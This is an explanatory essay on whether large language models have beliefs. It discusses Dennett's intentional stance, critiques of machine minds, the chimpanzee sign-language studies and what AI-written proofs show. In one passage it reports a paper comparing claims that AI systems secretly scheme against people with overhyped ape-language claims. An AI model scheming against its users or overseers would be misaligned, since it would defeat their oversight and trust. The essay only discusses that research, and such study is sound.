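Dennett's theory gives the same answer for the original and the copy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes his "intentional stance" as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, but can often guess it by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows its queen is in danger. Dennett held that a system is a believer if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has beliefs.

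He also rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality. Natural selection designed our brains, much as engineers design machines, so he thought our states are about things in the same derived way that a machine's can be.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions the common worry that a view like Dennett's may count chess computers and simple chatbots as believers. Dennett was willing to accept this for chess computers. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, is less of a problem than it seems. Many users thought it understood them, but anyone who tried to predict its replies on that assumption would soon have gone wrong. Block's imaginary table machine is a harder case, because treating it as a believer would predict its conversation perfectly. The fact that nobody could build one helps Dennett no more than it helped the behaviourists, since he too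 is saying what belief is.

The strategy also gives unclear results for some real systems. After researchers altered Claude's inner states, it said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued the passage in Spanish. If we assume Claude believed the passage was in French, we correctly predict its answer but not the language it wrote in. Dennett could say that there is no definite fact about what the model believes in such a case.

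### Two ways to debunk a machine's mind

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine two general strategies for showing that language models have no mental states. In one, which they call the robustness strategy, critics argue that a model lacks an ability if small changes to a test make it fail, just as an examiner would suspect a student who could answer only past exam questions.

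But a failure can have other causes. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. This is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also make odd mistakes with familiar material. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

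A single failure therefore proves little, but a pattern of failures can be good evidence about a particular ability, as it was for the network that predicted orbits. We can't tell from that network's failures whether another model has beliefs about planets.

The other strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, relies on how a model came to behave as it does or on how it works. In one version, mental states are unnecessary because training to predict text already explains whatever the model writes. Skinner argued the same way about Newton, and Blanshard's engine is again a good answer. Explaining what a model writes by its training rules out explaining it by inner states only if the two explanations compete, and they often don't. For example, a model may have learned to reason in order to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Grzankowski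 and colleagues add that "it only predicts text" is true whatever a model does, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will be able to do.

They admit that this version may succeed against claims of consciousness. The training text contains many descriptions of people's experiences, so a model could learn to produce similar descriptions whether or not it experienced anything.

In the other version of the etiological strategy, a model has the wrong kind of history to have mental states at all. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't rest on any idea of what the reader is thinking, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's thoughts because this helps it to predict what they will write or approve of. That is a good reply to a claim about what models can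 learn, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks, as Millikan does, that a state's history determines what it is about. Anyone who takes that view, though, first has to defend a disputed theory of meaning.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to language models is some evidence for doing so, though other evidence could outweigh it. This readiness has misled researchers before.

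### The apes that seemed to talk

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares recent claims that AI systems secretly scheme against people with earlier claims that apes had learned language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a young chimpanzee, Washoe, and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a name she had invented. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs and declared in 1978 that language no longer belonged only to humans.

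Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had studied under Skinner, had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by stamping a hoof, had likewise been responding to unintended cues from his trainer.

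Nim also seemed to have learned that producing many signs brought food or tickling sooner. One of his 16-sign "sentences" was a jumble of demands for an orange. Reinforcement explained this much better than knowledge of grammar. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure partly on excitement about the idea, and on researchers who loved their animals and stood to become famous. The researchers also relied on striking anecdotes and did not work out what else could explain them. Washoe may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. To tell which, we would need to know how often she put unrelated signs together.

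Language models are even easier to misread than apes, because they learned from human writing. The same risk applies to research on their inner states. The experiment on Claude's "rabbit" feature showed only that the feature affects which words the model writes, but the name makes it easy to assume that the feature is about rabbits. However, researchers can repeat a test on a model thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which the Gardners could not do with Washoe.

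### What a proof or a poem adds

Nobody knew the answers to the open Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled, so its success, unlike Nim's, can't be explained by people unintentionally giving the answers away. The proofs are strong evidence of skill and some evidence of understanding, at least if understanding doesn't require consciousness. We could get better evidence by asking the model related questions, such as which step fails if we drop one of the theorem's conditions. Lin recommends being cautious in this way, by describing a model's abilities task by task and not treating fluent writing as evidence of beliefs.

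Whether a proof also supports the claim that the model's states are about anything depends on which theory of intentionality is right:

| What intentionality depends on | Does it require consciousness? | What a new proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| The causal powers of brains (Searle) | Yes, in Searle's later work | Nothing |
| A speaker's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Not necessarily | Nothing by itself |
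| A word's history in a community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | No, unless intending does | Nothing |
| Selected function (Millikan) | No | Indirect evidence |
| Predictive success (Dennett) | No | Direct support |

The man in Searle's Chinese room could write out the proof by following rules, so for Searle the proof is no evidence that the machine's states are about anything. In his later work, Searle held that a state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious. He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated proof is still a proof, so producing one is still an achievement even if Searle is right about the machine's mind.

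Lean's formal language doesn't contain ambiguous words like "bat", but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that its symbols mean something only because mathematicians use them to mean it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require the intentions behind meaning to be conscious at the time, but they distinguish them from processes that could never be conscious, such as digestion. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that reference doesn't depend on skill, since Luke, in their example, refers to Peano while getting the mathematics wrong. They leave open whether intending something requires consciousness.

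On Millikan's theory, a proof is evidence that training selected states that help produce valid proofs. The evidence is not conclusive, because the accidental copy would write the same proof. Numbers don't cause anything, so on theories that also require a causal link, it is hard to say how even a mathematician's thoughts could be about them. Dennett's theory gives the proof the most weight, provided we can predict the model's work better by supposing it believes one lemma and doubts another.

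Blanshard thought that understanding was a conscious insight, and a proof doesn't show that its author experienced one. Grzankowski and colleagues think we can attribute beliefs to a machine in a modest sense without attributing experience to it. They think consciousness probably requires much more. A model's states could therefore be about prime numbers even if the model has never felt anything.

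A poem is usually weaker evidence than a proof that a model's states are about anything, because readers supply more of a poem's meaning. If a model writes a line in which "bat" could mean the animal or the club, readers may enjoy the double meaning whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. A model that has learned from the many poems people have written about grief could also write another without ever having lost anyone, though readers may assume that its author has grieved.
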